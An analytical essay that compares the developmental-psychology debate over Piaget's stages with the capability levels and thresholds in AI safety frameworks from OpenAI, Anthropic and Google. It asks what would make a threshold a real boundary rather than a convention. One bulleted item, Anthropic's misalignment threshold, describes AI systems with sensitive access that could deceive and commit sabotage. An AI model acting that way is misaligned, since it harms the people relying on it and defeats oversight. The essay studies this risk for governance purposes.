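# Do AI Capabilities Advance in Stages? Developmental Psychology and the Evidence for Governance Thresholds

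## What stages, levels and thresholds are

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, in which they name abilities that could make a system dangerous and promise particular safeguards for any system that has them. Many of these frameworks use capability levels, named bands of ability such as "High" or "Critical". Companies can keep that promise only if someone can tell which level a system has reached. Developmental psychologists have argued for over half a century about a similar question, whether children's thinking passes through distinct stages or improves continuously. They had to work out what a claim about stages means and what observations would count against it, and much of that work also applies to AI.

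A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can count as "Critical" in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many "hardened", or well-defended, real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The definition had not changed in the meantime, but OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run more tests. The classification mattered because OpenAI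 delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Yet no test score settles how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be, and the framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

### An if-then commitment, worked through

The promise in such a framework is an if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes in general form. Before any model has capability X, the developer promises that protections Y will be in place if one does, and that it will delay release or further development if those protections are not ready.

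In the Carnegie Endowment's example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that users cannot get that help from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. The "if" half of this promise is a capability threshold, the ability at which the framework requires new safeguards. People who expect the ability next year can sign the same promise as people who expect it never to arrive, because the first group expects protections soon and the second expects to do little more than some testing.

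Developers could base thresholds on something other than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the main options. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce a risky model with less of it. Risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, come closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use them, but AI has little history from which to estimate the probabilities. Most frameworks have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. According to the Forum, one open question is how to determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

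The weapons example shows why the question stays open. The direct test would be to recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give some of them the model, and see whether they build and release the weapon more often than those with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can approximate it with laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties using a harmless organism. These tasks are slow and expensive, so most of the tests that the Carnegie Endowment found in use in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and were deliberately easier than the real task.

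A model that fails an easier test almost certainly cannot guide a novice through the whole project, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. As models improve, evaluators therefore lose their grounds for ruling the ability out some time before they have grounds for ruling it in. OpenAI was roughly in this position with Astra in early August. One remedy is a buffer, where the developer promises to act when tests suggest that the ability is near.

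A scheme of levels sets several such thresholds in one subject, and a level is the band between one threshold and the next. In biology, for instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process with no human involved. Whether the abilities themselves change at these thresholds is a separate question, which psychologists took up earlier.

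### Piaget's stages and the glass of water

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) proposed that children's thinking develops through four stages. *Cognitive Development in Childhood*, an open textbook chapter from Noba, explains that Piaget meant by a stage a period in which a child reasons in a similar way about many problems that look quite different. The stages come in a fixed order, and the thinking in each differs fundamentally from the thinking in the others.

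In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about 2, infants think largely by perceiving and handling things. Before about nine months, a baby whose toy disappears under a cloth usually does not try to get it back. In the preoperational stage, up to 6 or 7, children learn to use language, draw and play pretend, but they tend to focus on a single dimension of a problem. In the concrete operational stage, up to 11 or 12, they reason logically about actual objects but do not yet experiment systematically. A child trying to find out what affects a pendulum's swing may put the heaviest weight on the shortest string, push it hardest, and conclude that weight matters, as he already believed. In the formal operational stage, the last, children can reason from a hypothesis and test it properly.

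Piaget's best-known evidence for the transition from the second stage to the third comes from the conservation task. An adult shows a child two identical glasses with equal amounts of water, pours the water from one into a taller, thinner glass as the child watches, and asks whether the two amounts are still the same. Children under about 7 generally say the taller glass has more. The University of Geneva dates Piaget's main book on the subject, written with Bärbel Inhelder, to 1941.

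In a version with beads, the child makes the numbers equal by putting a blue bead into one container each time a red bead goes into another, then tips the red beads into a taller, thinner container. New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development* reprints a passage in which Piaget reports that until about age six and a half, children believe the number has changed. Some think there are more beads because the column is higher, and others think there are fewer because it is thinner. When the experimenter asks where the extra beads came from, the child is surprised by the question and has no interest in it.

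This understandably looked like a sudden change in kind. A textbook from Macmillan describes young children as "unshakable" in the belief that the taller column holds more, and equally unshakable a year or two later in the belief that the amounts are equal. The older child seems to be reasoning rather than estimating. If children were only getting better at judging volume, we would expect their errors to shrink. Piaget found that older children gave the same three reasons whatever the materials. In the case of water, they said that nobody had added or removed any, that you could pour it back, and that it had gained in height what it lost in width. All three reasons concern what happened to the water, whereas the younger child attends to how it looks now. Younger children make the corresponding mistake when an adult rolls a ball of clay into a sausage or spreads out a row of coins. Piaget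 attributed children's later success on all these tasks to a single reorganisation of thought.

The opposing view is that thinking improves through many small gains in memory, attention, knowledge and technique. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, connect the disagreement to two research traditions. Structuralists such as Piaget asked how behaviour is organised and how that organisation changes. Functionalists, who drew on behaviourism and information-processing research, asked what processes produce the change. Textbooks often illustrate gradual change with a tree trunk that widens a little every year, and stages with a ladybird that changes from a larva into a very different adult form.

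On the continuous view, the sudden change in children's answers about the glass of water can come from the form of the question, which allows only "more", "less" or "the same". Suppose that a child pays slightly less attention to height each month and slightly more to the act of pouring. She will answer "more" for a long time and then switch to "the same" when the balance tips, even though her thinking has changed gradually. This account has more trouble explaining the children's reasons, because "you could pour it back" is hardly a stronger version of "it's higher". To make the account convincing, its defenders would need to show that children pick up such ideas for one material and one situation at a time. The dispute has continued for decades since Piaget's death. *The Evolution of Developmental Theories Since Piaget* identifies nine later theoretical views, all of them reactions against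 some or all of four assumptions in Piaget's account, including the assumption that there are stages.

### Three claims inside the word "level"

When people say that a child or an AI model has "reached a new level", they may mean that an ability rose a great deal in a short time. They may mean that those who have reached the level differ in kind, not just in degree, from those who have not. A company or government may mean that this is the point at which a policy should take effect. These meanings often occur together in conversation, but none of them implies the others, as everyday cases show.

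Liquid water and steam differ in kind, and water boils at a fixed temperature. But the change from one to the other can be slow. At constant heat, a kettle takes more than six times as long to boil dry as it took to reach boiling from room temperature. Some safety rules also need a threshold below the boiling point, because water scalds skin at much lower temperatures.

A child's height is the reverse case. Macmillan's *Development Is Both Continuous and Discontinuous*, a section of a textbook on child development, describes measurements of one child from birth to 18. Growth looked smooth when measured every six months, but daily measurements showed occasional "growth days" scattered among many days with no growth. So growth can be abrupt, at least on a fine enough time scale, but nobody thinks a child who gains half a centimetre overnight has changed in kind.

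A speed limit has neither property. If the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, a car at 51 works the same way as a car at 49 and is barely more dangerous. The limit still makes sense, because danger rises with speed, and drivers and police need to agree on a number.

Statements about AI easily combine these claims. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, describes the model in one sentence as both "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" and meeting the Critical threshold. The first claim is about the size of the gain, and the second is about which side of a line the model is on. A model can improve greatly without reaching a threshold, or cross it with a tiny gain if the previous model was already close.

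OpenAI's definition of its top level, "Critical", raises a similar problem. OpenAI reserves the level for capabilities that risk a "qualitatively new threat vector". The threat is different in kind, but the underlying skill might have risen quite steadily. In the same way, a river can rise a centimetre an hour all night and flood the town only when it tops the embankment.

In this report, a real boundary is a point at which an ability changes in kind or jumps, regardless of where policy draws its line. The boiling point of water is a physical example. A conventional line is a cut-off that people place on a continuum for practical reasons, such as a speed limit.

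Two systems can differ greatly even if no real boundary lies between them. The Macmillan textbook illustrates this with a drive from New York to San Francisco. The green hills of the East, the flat Midwest and the Rocky Mountains are very different, but neighbouring stretches of road look much alike, and whether Ohio is the last eastern state or the first midwestern one is a matter of choice. Similarly, a model that can break into a well-protected browser is far more capable than one that can only explain what a software flaw is, but that difference alone does not show whether the skill changed in kind along the way. A conventional boundary can still be well or badly chosen. Speed limits are conventional, for example, but people can use evidence on crashes to argue about whether they are set correctly.

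### Where the comparison with children stops

We can use developmental psychologists' reasoning about what distinguishes a stage from a convenient label without assuming that AI models pass through Piaget's four stages. This takes some care, because observing a child is different from observing a line of AI models.

A psychologist can test the same child every week and watch her learn to solve a problem at seven that she couldn't solve at five. AI models, however, are built separately. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, but comparing them is more like comparing two children than testing one child twice. The models may differ because of more training, new methods, or a decision to concentrate on a particular skill.

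The separation is not complete. OpenAI also applies its framework to updates of existing models and to distilled models (smaller ones that learn from the outputs of larger ones) if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. When its forecasts warrant it, the company tests checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A model can also keep changing under the same name. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI mentions further runs of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts, for "future versions of Astra".

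The closest match to a child's growth is a single training run, in which one system changes step by step. A training run is in some respects easier to study, because researchers can test a saved checkpoint repeatedly without it learning from the tests, and can repeat the run with one condition changed. But a training run has no natural equivalent of age. Researchers can chart progress against the number of training steps, the amount of data or the computing power, and a curve that looks abrupt on one of these scales may look gradual on another. There is also less reason to expect a common order of development in models that different companies train on different material than in children, who share a biology.

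The public mostly sees finished releases, which come months apart. Sparse measurements hid the jumps in the child's height chart, but with AI models they can make smooth progress inside a company look like a series of jumps, because the best publicly visible ability stays flat between releases and rises suddenly on launch day.

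## What would make a developmental stage real

Psychologists have meant more by a stage than a sudden rise in test scores. John Flavell, whose 1963 book helped popularise Piaget in North America, distinguished four properties of stages in *Stage-related properties of cognitive development* (1971). In the usual picture, the abilities in a stage form an organised structure, differ in kind from earlier abilities, appear abruptly, and appear together.

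Abilities form a structure when they depend on and support one another. A child who knows that you could pour the water back and that the water gained in height what it lost in width can use each idea to check the other. The change is qualitative if she goes from judging by eye to reasoning about the pouring. It is abrupt if the new way of thinking takes over quickly and then stays much the same until the next transition. Flavell calls it concurrence when abilities appear together. If concurrence holds, a child who comes to understand the water task should manage the clay and the coins at about the same age.

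Flavell thought that development did involve qualitative change and organised structure, though the structure was looser than Piaget's. He rejected abruptness because a new ability typically goes on improving for years, often past the age at which its stage is meant to end. There is therefore no settled period in which the child is simply "in" the stage. He also found that concurrence was rare and suggested that a stage theory could do without it. But if the abilities in a stage appear years apart, we need some other reason to group them.

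### Piaget's five criteria

Piaget held that stages exist in children, and are not just divisions he had drawn for convenience, and that five criteria could show this. In *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, Brainerd (1978) sets out the criteria and asks whether meeting them would prove that stages exist.

Most writers treated a fixed sequence as the decisive criterion. Children in one society may reach a stage years later than children in another, as long as all children go through the stages in the same order. In Piaget's example, children in New Guinea might grasp ideas from Euclidean geometry, such as distance and angle, at a different age from children in Geneva. But both groups should first grasp topological ideas, such as whether one thing is inside another.

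Piaget's structure criterion was that each stage has its own organisation of thought, which he usually described with algebra. In one of his problems, a snail sits on a strip of cardboard, and the snail and the cardboard can each move towards or away from a line on the table. We can do four things to this system: leave it alone (I), reverse the snail (N), reverse the cardboard (R), or reverse both (C). Any two of these in a row amount to one of the four. For example, N followed by R gives C, and N followed by N gives I. Mathematicians call this pattern the Klein four-group. Piaget reported that children do not solve the snail problem, or many others with this pattern, until adolescence. He concluded that the pattern is a structure of formal operational thought.

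Piaget used "integration" to mean that each stage incorporates the one before it. A proportion is a relation between relations, so a child who sees that 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6 must already be able to relate 2 to 4. Consolidation means that each stage completes some abilities while it prepares others. In the preoperational stage, children learn that poured water is still the same water, which prepares them to see later that it is still the same amount.

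Equilibration is the vaguest of the five. Piaget believed a child's thinking settles into a balance, loses it, and settles again into a more stable one. He never specified what an observer should see, but Brainerd takes the idea to imply bursts of new abilities separated by quieter periods. Inhelder, for instance, suggested that concrete operational abilities are absent before five or six, develop rapidly after that, and are nearly all present by eight.

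### Brainerd's argument

Some stages are only metaphors, in Brainerd's view, and most of the rest are descriptions. A descriptive stage is a slice of a changing record, and two psychologists can slice the same record differently without either being wrong. Brainerd was happy to accept Piaget's stages as descriptions. He denied that they explain anything, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

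1. A stage explains a behaviour only if it has a cause that someone can measure without measuring the behaviour itself.
2. Piaget proposed some general causes, above all equilibration, but nobody had a way to measure them apart from children's performance on the tasks.
3. Piaget's five criteria might have shown indirectly that some common cause exists, but either they cannot show this or the evidence goes against them.
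4. So Piaget's stages describe what children do at different ages and do not explain why they do it.

Brainerd illustrates the need for a separate measurement with a mother who asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb. A follower of Freud answers that he is in the oral stage. If the only evidence that a child is in the oral stage is that he sucks things, the mother has learned nothing new.

He contrasts this with the biologist George Coghill's work on salamander embryos. Coghill described five stages of movement, from the first muscle contractions to swimming, and the events in the nervous system that go with each stage. Researchers can observe these events without watching the embryo move, so someone who explains a movement with "because it is in that stage" is saying something about the embryo's nerves.

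When psychologists taught conservation to groups of children, some learned well and others poorly, and Piaget's colleagues used the children's stages to explain the difference. Some school programmes went further and advised teachers never to teach anything beyond a child's current stage. Brainerd argued that this advice loses its basis if stages only describe what children already do.

It is easy to make the same circular argument about AI. If evaluators classify a model as "Critical" because it broke into well-defended systems without help, they cannot then explain the break-ins by saying that the model is Critical. The label may still help them decide what safeguards to apply, but it gives no reason to expect any ability beyond those used to assign it.

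### When the tasks force the order

Brainerd's best-known objection is that a fixed sequence can follow from what the tests measure, whatever is happening in the child's mind. If task B consists of task A plus something more, a child may be able to do neither, only A, or both. If a child seems to manage B without A, one of the tests must be faulty. Brainerd calls such an order a measurement sequence.

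His example is arithmetic. Multiplication is repeated addition, so children everywhere learn to add before they learn to multiply, and nobody learns to differentiate polynomials before learning to multiply. These orders are universal, but they give us no reason to think that there is an "adding stage" that biology brings to an end. The order needs no explanation, although we still need to explain how children learn to multiply.

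Many of Piaget's sequences look like this. Formal operations work on the results of concrete operations, so they can hardly come first. The objection also covers integration and consolidation, which in practice predict that one set of abilities will precede another. It applies to AI too. To pass a test of taking over a whole computer network, a model must first get into the network. If every company's models pass a break-in test before the takeover test, that order may result from how the tests are designed and be no evidence of how models develop.

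Brainerd objects to the structure criterion on other grounds. The four-group describes the snail problem, but showing that it also describes how a child solves the problem takes further evidence. Even a good description of a child's reasoning would not explain where that reasoning came from. The same pattern also appears in much easier problems. In the conservation task with two rows of objects, the experimenter can lengthen or shorten either row, which gives the same four operations, yet children solve this task years before adolescence.

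The remaining criterion, equilibration, is the only one that Brainerd was willing to accept as evidence. If many abilities rose together in a burst and then levelled off, he thought it would be reasonable to suspect a common cause, even before anyone had found it. Hormones cause a similar pattern of growth in puberty. But by 1978 most researchers had concluded that the abilities on Piaget's list develop gradually.

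### What the critics said in reply

Several commentaries printed with Brainerd's article attack his standard of explanation. Robert Ennis of the University of Illinois pointed out that scientists used atoms, molecules and genes to explain things long before they could measure them separately. In his everyday example, you ask why the boss snapped at you, and a colleague says the boss is in a grumpy mood. Even if the colleague's only evidence is that the boss has been snapping at everyone, you learn that it was probably not your fault and that it may happen again today.

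I think Ennis is right that Brainerd's rule is too strict as a definition of explanation.

Scientists accepted genes and atoms, however, because they explained many different kinds of observation. There is much less reason to believe in a stage that explains only the test results that define it. William Kurtines of Florida International University thought that Brainerd should instead have criticised most stage theories for not naming any plausible cause, measurable or not.

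Flavell and Katherine Nelson of Yale objected that Brainerd had treated two questions as one: what causes a child to enter a stage, and what effects being in that stage has. The gears of a clock explain why the hands move, even to someone who has no idea how the clock was made. Similarly, a child's way of thinking could explain her answers before anyone knows how she came to think that way. This reply works only if psychologists can find out how she thinks from something other than the answers they want to explain.

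Kurt Fischer, then at the University of Denver, argued that a theory of structures explains development if it correctly predicts which abilities will appear in order and which will appear together, including abilities that nobody has tested yet. The periodic table explains chemistry in this sense. Fischer thought Piaget's theory does explain development, but that its predictions about order are often wrong and its predictions about timing are usually wrong.

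He also warned that psychologists had tested the timing badly. Many relied on correlations between tasks, but any two things that change with age will correlate in a group of children of different ages. His team found a correlation of 0.88 between shoe size and skill at classifying objects among children aged 2 to 7.

*In Defense of Piaget's Theory* (1996), by Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado, renewed the defence by answering ten common criticisms. They argue that Piaget used structures to classify forms of reasoning, not as hidden mechanisms that produce every answer. In their account, it matters whether a child sees that the two amounts of water must be equal, and a structure describes the kind of reasoning that makes this answer seem necessary to her. On this reading, the theory never implied that all the abilities in a stage should arrive together, so it isn't contradicted by a décalage,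 a gap in time between mastering tasks that are supposed to need the same structure.

This may well be the fairest reading of Piaget, but it makes the theory harder to test. Ellen Markman of Stanford had already complained in 1978 that there was no rule for telling a décalage from counterevidence. In the same set of commentaries, Thomas Berndt of Yale wrote that anyone who gives up simultaneous acquisition must find other evidence that a stage describes a child's thinking in general. People use claims about AI levels to predict what a model will be able to do, so the version of stage theory with testable predictions is more useful for such claims.

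The critics' objections were stronger on measurement sequences. Whether one task contains another depends on how children solve it, which logic alone cannot settle. Berndt noted that a child who memorised the multiplication tables might multiply before she could add. Brainerd had said that children conserve weight later than amount because the weight test also requires them to use a pan balance. Flavell replied that researchers could test only children who know how to use one, and he expected weight would still come later. Fischer reported that preschool children could act out a story with three independent dolls before they could act out a certain kind of story with two, although the two-doll story looks simpler.

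A fixed order can be evidence for stages if the reverse order was possible. Brainerd was right that a universal sequence does not prove that stages exist, but that does not make every sequence an artefact of the tests.

His claim that easier tasks share the four-group pattern also has an answer. Berndt observed that a child can solve the two-row task by thinking only that someone could push the longer row back together. So even if the task contains all four operations, the child needs only one of them to solve it.

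Annette Karmiloff-Smith of the University of Geneva described an experiment that comes closer to showing a difference in kind. Seven-year-olds who learn to balance a beam by multiplying weight by distance appear to do as well as twelve-year-olds. Both groups still succeed when the experimenter moves the pivot off centre and lets them hang weights only at the ends. But when asked to add two more weights to the balanced beam, the seven-year-olds, unlike the twelve-year-olds, put an identical weight on each end, as if the arms were the same length. Adding the weights showed that the two groups had been giving the same answers for different reasons.

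### Levels without Piaget's stages

Few psychologists now defend stages in Piaget's form. Barrouillet (2015), in *Theories of cognitive development*, reports that the field largely turned to separate theories of abilities such as memory, language and reasoning. The neo-Piagetians, including Juan Pascual-Leone, Robbie Case and Graeme Halford, were notable exceptions. They kept the idea that some changes affect many abilities, but tried to explain those changes by how much information a child can handle at once.

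Pascual-Leone proposed that children can keep about one idea active at age three or four, and that this capacity grows by roughly one idea every two years, up to about seven in mid-adolescence. A child should then be unable to do a task that requires holding three ideas together until her capacity reaches three. On this view, children master conservation late because they must keep height, width and the act of pouring in mind at the same time.

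Case gave working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, a similar role. He thought much of its growth comes from practice, because a child who counts or compares quickly has more room left for remembering. In 1982, he and two colleagues tested this by having adults count with made-up number words. The adults counted about as slowly as six-year-olds and could remember only about as many totals. Case later argued that children also build separate networks of concepts for areas such as number, space and social life, so a child can be more advanced in one area than another.

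This largely meets Brainerd's demand, because a psychologist can measure memory span without giving the child a conservation task. But someone has to decide how many ideas a task requires, and Fischer pointed out in his commentary that psychologists had no agreed method for breaking a task into the skills it uses. An analyst who adjusts the count after seeing the results is once again only describing them. Also, smooth improvement in memory does not by itself produce stages, even if it makes tasks possible one after another.

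John and Janice Baldwin of the University of California, Santa Barbara, described something similar in monkeys in their commentary on Brainerd. Infants first cling to their mothers, then explore their surroundings, and then play with other young monkeys, which looks like a series of stages. The Baldwins attributed this sequence to one gradual process, in which familiar things become boring and the infant gets used to stronger stimulation. Infants in cages with little to explore move through the sequence more slowly, and some never reach social play.

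In Fischer's theory, each skill is tied to a particular kind of task, so a child's skills with numbers may be more or less complex than her skills with people. But each child also has an upper limit, called the optimal level, that even extensive training cannot take her past. The more these limits agree across areas, the stronger the case for something like a stage. In a later paper, Flavell suggested that a child's capacity for processing information may also limit how uneven her abilities can be. He concluded that psychologists who knew where to look might find development more stage-like than many of them believed.

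Fischer and Bullock found broad agreement among such theories on four reorganisations between the ages of 4 and 18, which they call levels:

- At about 4, children begin to relate two ideas, such as the roles of doctor and patient.
- At 6 or 7, they can handle several relations at once, and understand that a man can be both doctor and father to the same girl.
- At 10 to 12, they can use a general definition, for instance of a noun.
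- At 14 to 16, they can relate abstract ideas to each other, such as liberal and conservative politics.

These levels are a weaker idea than Piaget's stages, since they allow for gradual change and large differences between subjects. Even so, Fischer and Bullock complained that researchers rarely said how big a qualitative change must be to count as a level. Learning to add is a qualitative change, but nobody would call it a new level of thought. Fischer and Bullock suggested looking for two signs that had proved useful with infants: a spurt on a continuous scale, and a temporary drop in the stability of performance across a set of tasks.

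They also showed that whether children seem to follow the same sequence depends heavily on how the levels are worded. A boy might learn to act out a father in pretend play and then add a mother, while a girl learns the roles in the opposite order. Their sequences differ when described in detail but match when described as "one role, then two roles, then two roles interacting". Someone who defines levels broadly enough can find the same steps in almost everyone, and this could also be why different companies' models all seem to go through the same stages.

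By 2015, many researchers attributed general changes in children's thinking to executive functions, the skills of holding goals in mind, resisting impulses and switching between rules. Barrouillet describes evidence that these skills help children build a new understanding of biology between the ages of about 5 and 12, but their role in children's understanding of other minds is more disputed. Psychologists have separate tests for these skills, as they do for memory span, so they can look for a general cause of development without first assuming that there are stages.

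### Five things to check

Based on this dispute, there are five properties to look for before calling a level a stage, in children or in AI models. Observers can mistake something else for each of these properties.

| Property | What would count as evidence | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | The ability rises quickly between longer periods of little change, on a fine scale and with frequent tests | A pass mark that turns a gradual gain into a sudden pass |
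| Concurrence | Several abilities change at about the same time in the same individual | Abilities that all improve with age, or with larger models, for unrelated reasons |
| Fixed order not forced by the tasks | Individuals master the abilities in the same order, although the reverse was possible | A later task that contains the earlier one |
| Difference in kind | Those past the line solve problems in a different way, which shows when the problem changes | The same method, only faster or more reliable |
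| Independently measured cause | Something other than the test results changes at the boundary and predicts the new abilities | A level's name, offered as the reason for the results that define it |

Researchers have to choose a pass mark, and that choice can make gradual change look sudden. In his commentary on Brainerd, Lewis Lipsitt of Brown University noted that a psychologist can say an animal has "learned" when it responds correctly on 50 per cent of trials, or on 80 per cent. The animal does not change at the moment it reaches either figure. Averages, on the other hand, can hide sudden changes. Sue Taylor Parker of Sonoma State College pointed out that most of the evidence for gradual development came from comparing groups of children of different ages. If each child improves suddenly, but at a different age, the group average will still rise smoothly.

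A stage in Piaget's full sense would have all five properties, while Flavell was willing to call changes stages even if they were neither abrupt nor simultaneous. A real boundary in a single ability would need only a jump or a change in kind. But if a model's skill at finding software flaws jumped, we could not infer that its skill in biology had jumped too without evidence of concurrence or a common cause.

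## How AI capability levels are defined

Some AI level schemes describe how far systems have advanced, and others specify when a developer should add safeguards. The schemes are also worded differently, so some make stronger claims than others.

### Scales that describe ability

The best-known descriptive scheme is "Levels of AGI", which a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The team rated systems on performance and generality. Most of the performance levels compare a system with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Below these are "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person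 or slightly better, and level 0, for software with no AI. Generality separates systems that do one narrow task from those that do a wide range, so a chess program can be Superhuman but narrow.

The team placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes the next level up, "Competent AGI", as a "stage" that no public system had reached. But a percentile cut cannot by itself be a stage. Any distribution has a 50th, 90th and 99th percentile, including adult height, and the tallest 1 per cent of adults do not differ in kind from the rest. The order of the levels is also automatic, because no system can pass the 90th percentile without passing the 50th. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence. A model could even drop a level without changing, if skilled adults got better at the task.

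Percentiles also distort the speed of progress. Suppose that skilled adults' scores on some test follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A model that improves from 98 to 102 goes from about the 45th percentile to the 55th, and becomes Competent. The same four-point gain from 136 to 140 moves it from about the 99.2nd percentile to the 99.6th and leaves it at the same level. Because skilled adults' scores cluster around the average, a model whose score rises at a constant rate will seem to improve quickly as it passes the average skilled adult and then slow down.

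The definition of generality comes closer to a claim about stages, since a general system has to reach the required percentile on most of a wide range of tasks. But this is a rule for awarding the label, and it does not require skills to develop concurrently. A system whose skills reached the required percentile years apart would still earn the label once enough of them had done so.

The same team set out a separate scale of autonomy, in which AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use. A hospital might use a very capable model only as a consultant, so the autonomy level describes how the hospital uses the model more than what the model can do.

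In its 2025 AI Capability Indicators, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine human abilities, such as language, problem solving and vision. Each ability has its own five-level scale that ends at human equivalence, and each level describes what systems can do. These descriptions can make neighbouring levels sound different in kind even if the ability improves gradually, as it does between piano exam grades. Using nine scales instead of one avoids assuming that the abilities rise together.

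### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 revision kept only the top two. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI "streamlined" the levels so that each threshold matched a specific commitment. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model rated either Low or Medium, so the line between them mattered much less. That is a good reason to remove a line drawn by convention, but it would not justify merging natural stages such as larva and pupa, which are distinct even if they need the same care.

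OpenAI now sets High and Critical thresholds in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful flaws and the attacks that exploit them. OpenAI uses stronger wording for the two routes to Critical that it considered in Astra's case. The first requires "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second requires "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

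Much of the difference between these definitions is one of degree. The targets go from "reasonably hardened" to "hardened", and the flaws go from useful ones to ones of every severity in many systems. Only the word "novel" suggests a different kind of ability, since a model could keep getting better at known attacks without ever inventing one. But how new a strategy has to be is also a judgement of degree, because OpenAI's examples of novel operations include those that use a new zero-day, and a model at High may already be finding new flaws automatically.

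OpenAI does claim that the threat differs in kind at Critical, where it has "no ready precedent". Whether a threat has a precedent depends on history as well as on the model. If the first model to make such an attack possible were followed five years later by an equally capable one, only the first would pose an unprecedented threat.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023 and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original ASLs as names for the required safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the term "previously also referred to models". Anthropic stopped using it for models in October 2024, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the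 ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures.

A set of safeguards cannot be a stage either. Laboratories generally work with both tuberculosis and yellow fever at biosafety level 3, although a bacterium causes one and a virus causes the other. A technician can learn from the shared level which precautions to take, but hardly anything about how the two pathogens work. Similarly, two AI models might need the same protections, one because it is good at biology and the other because it is good at breaking into computers. A model might also need stronger protections next year simply because thieves have become more skilled.

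In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This in effect denies concurrence, and it is the most direct statement about stages in any of the company schemes. However, Anthropic made the statement to justify dropping a commitment it found needlessly complex, and the changelog cites no data to support it.

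Anthropic has also relied on progress being smooth. Its first policy set the buffer before a threshold at a sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods). In the October 2024 entry of the policy's public history, Anthropic admitted that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal for the time being because improvements were happening "more smoothly with scale". If an ability improved suddenly, a model could pass through the whole buffer between tests.

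Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only for the protections on its existing models. For future abilities it found lists of controls too rigid, and it now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make about safety. The version of July 2026 has four thresholds:

- Known types of chemical and biological weapon: the AI can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
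- New types of weapon: the AI can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception, so that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
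- Automated research: the AI can replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work. Anthropic assesses this only for AI research at present.

Two of these thresholds depend heavily on circumstances outside the model. If universities trained thousands more weapons-relevant specialists, expertise would stop being the main obstacle, and a model that replaced it would matter less. The misalignment threshold depends on how much people trust a model and what they let it access. Anthropic's heading for the whole list is "Capability or usage threshold". The same model might be below the threshold as a writing assistant and above it once a company lets it help train its successor. In Piaget's theory, by contrast, a change of setting such as a new school would not by itself move a child into the formal operational stage.

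### Google's Critical and Tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. Danger can therefore rise sharply when a model gains the last capability in the set, even if every capability grows gradually. Unlike the abilities that make up a developmental stage, those in a CCL need not be related or emerge at about the same time.

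In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counts five CCLs in this version. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI that accelerates AI research and AI that automates it. Google calls all five "level 1", though none has a level 2.

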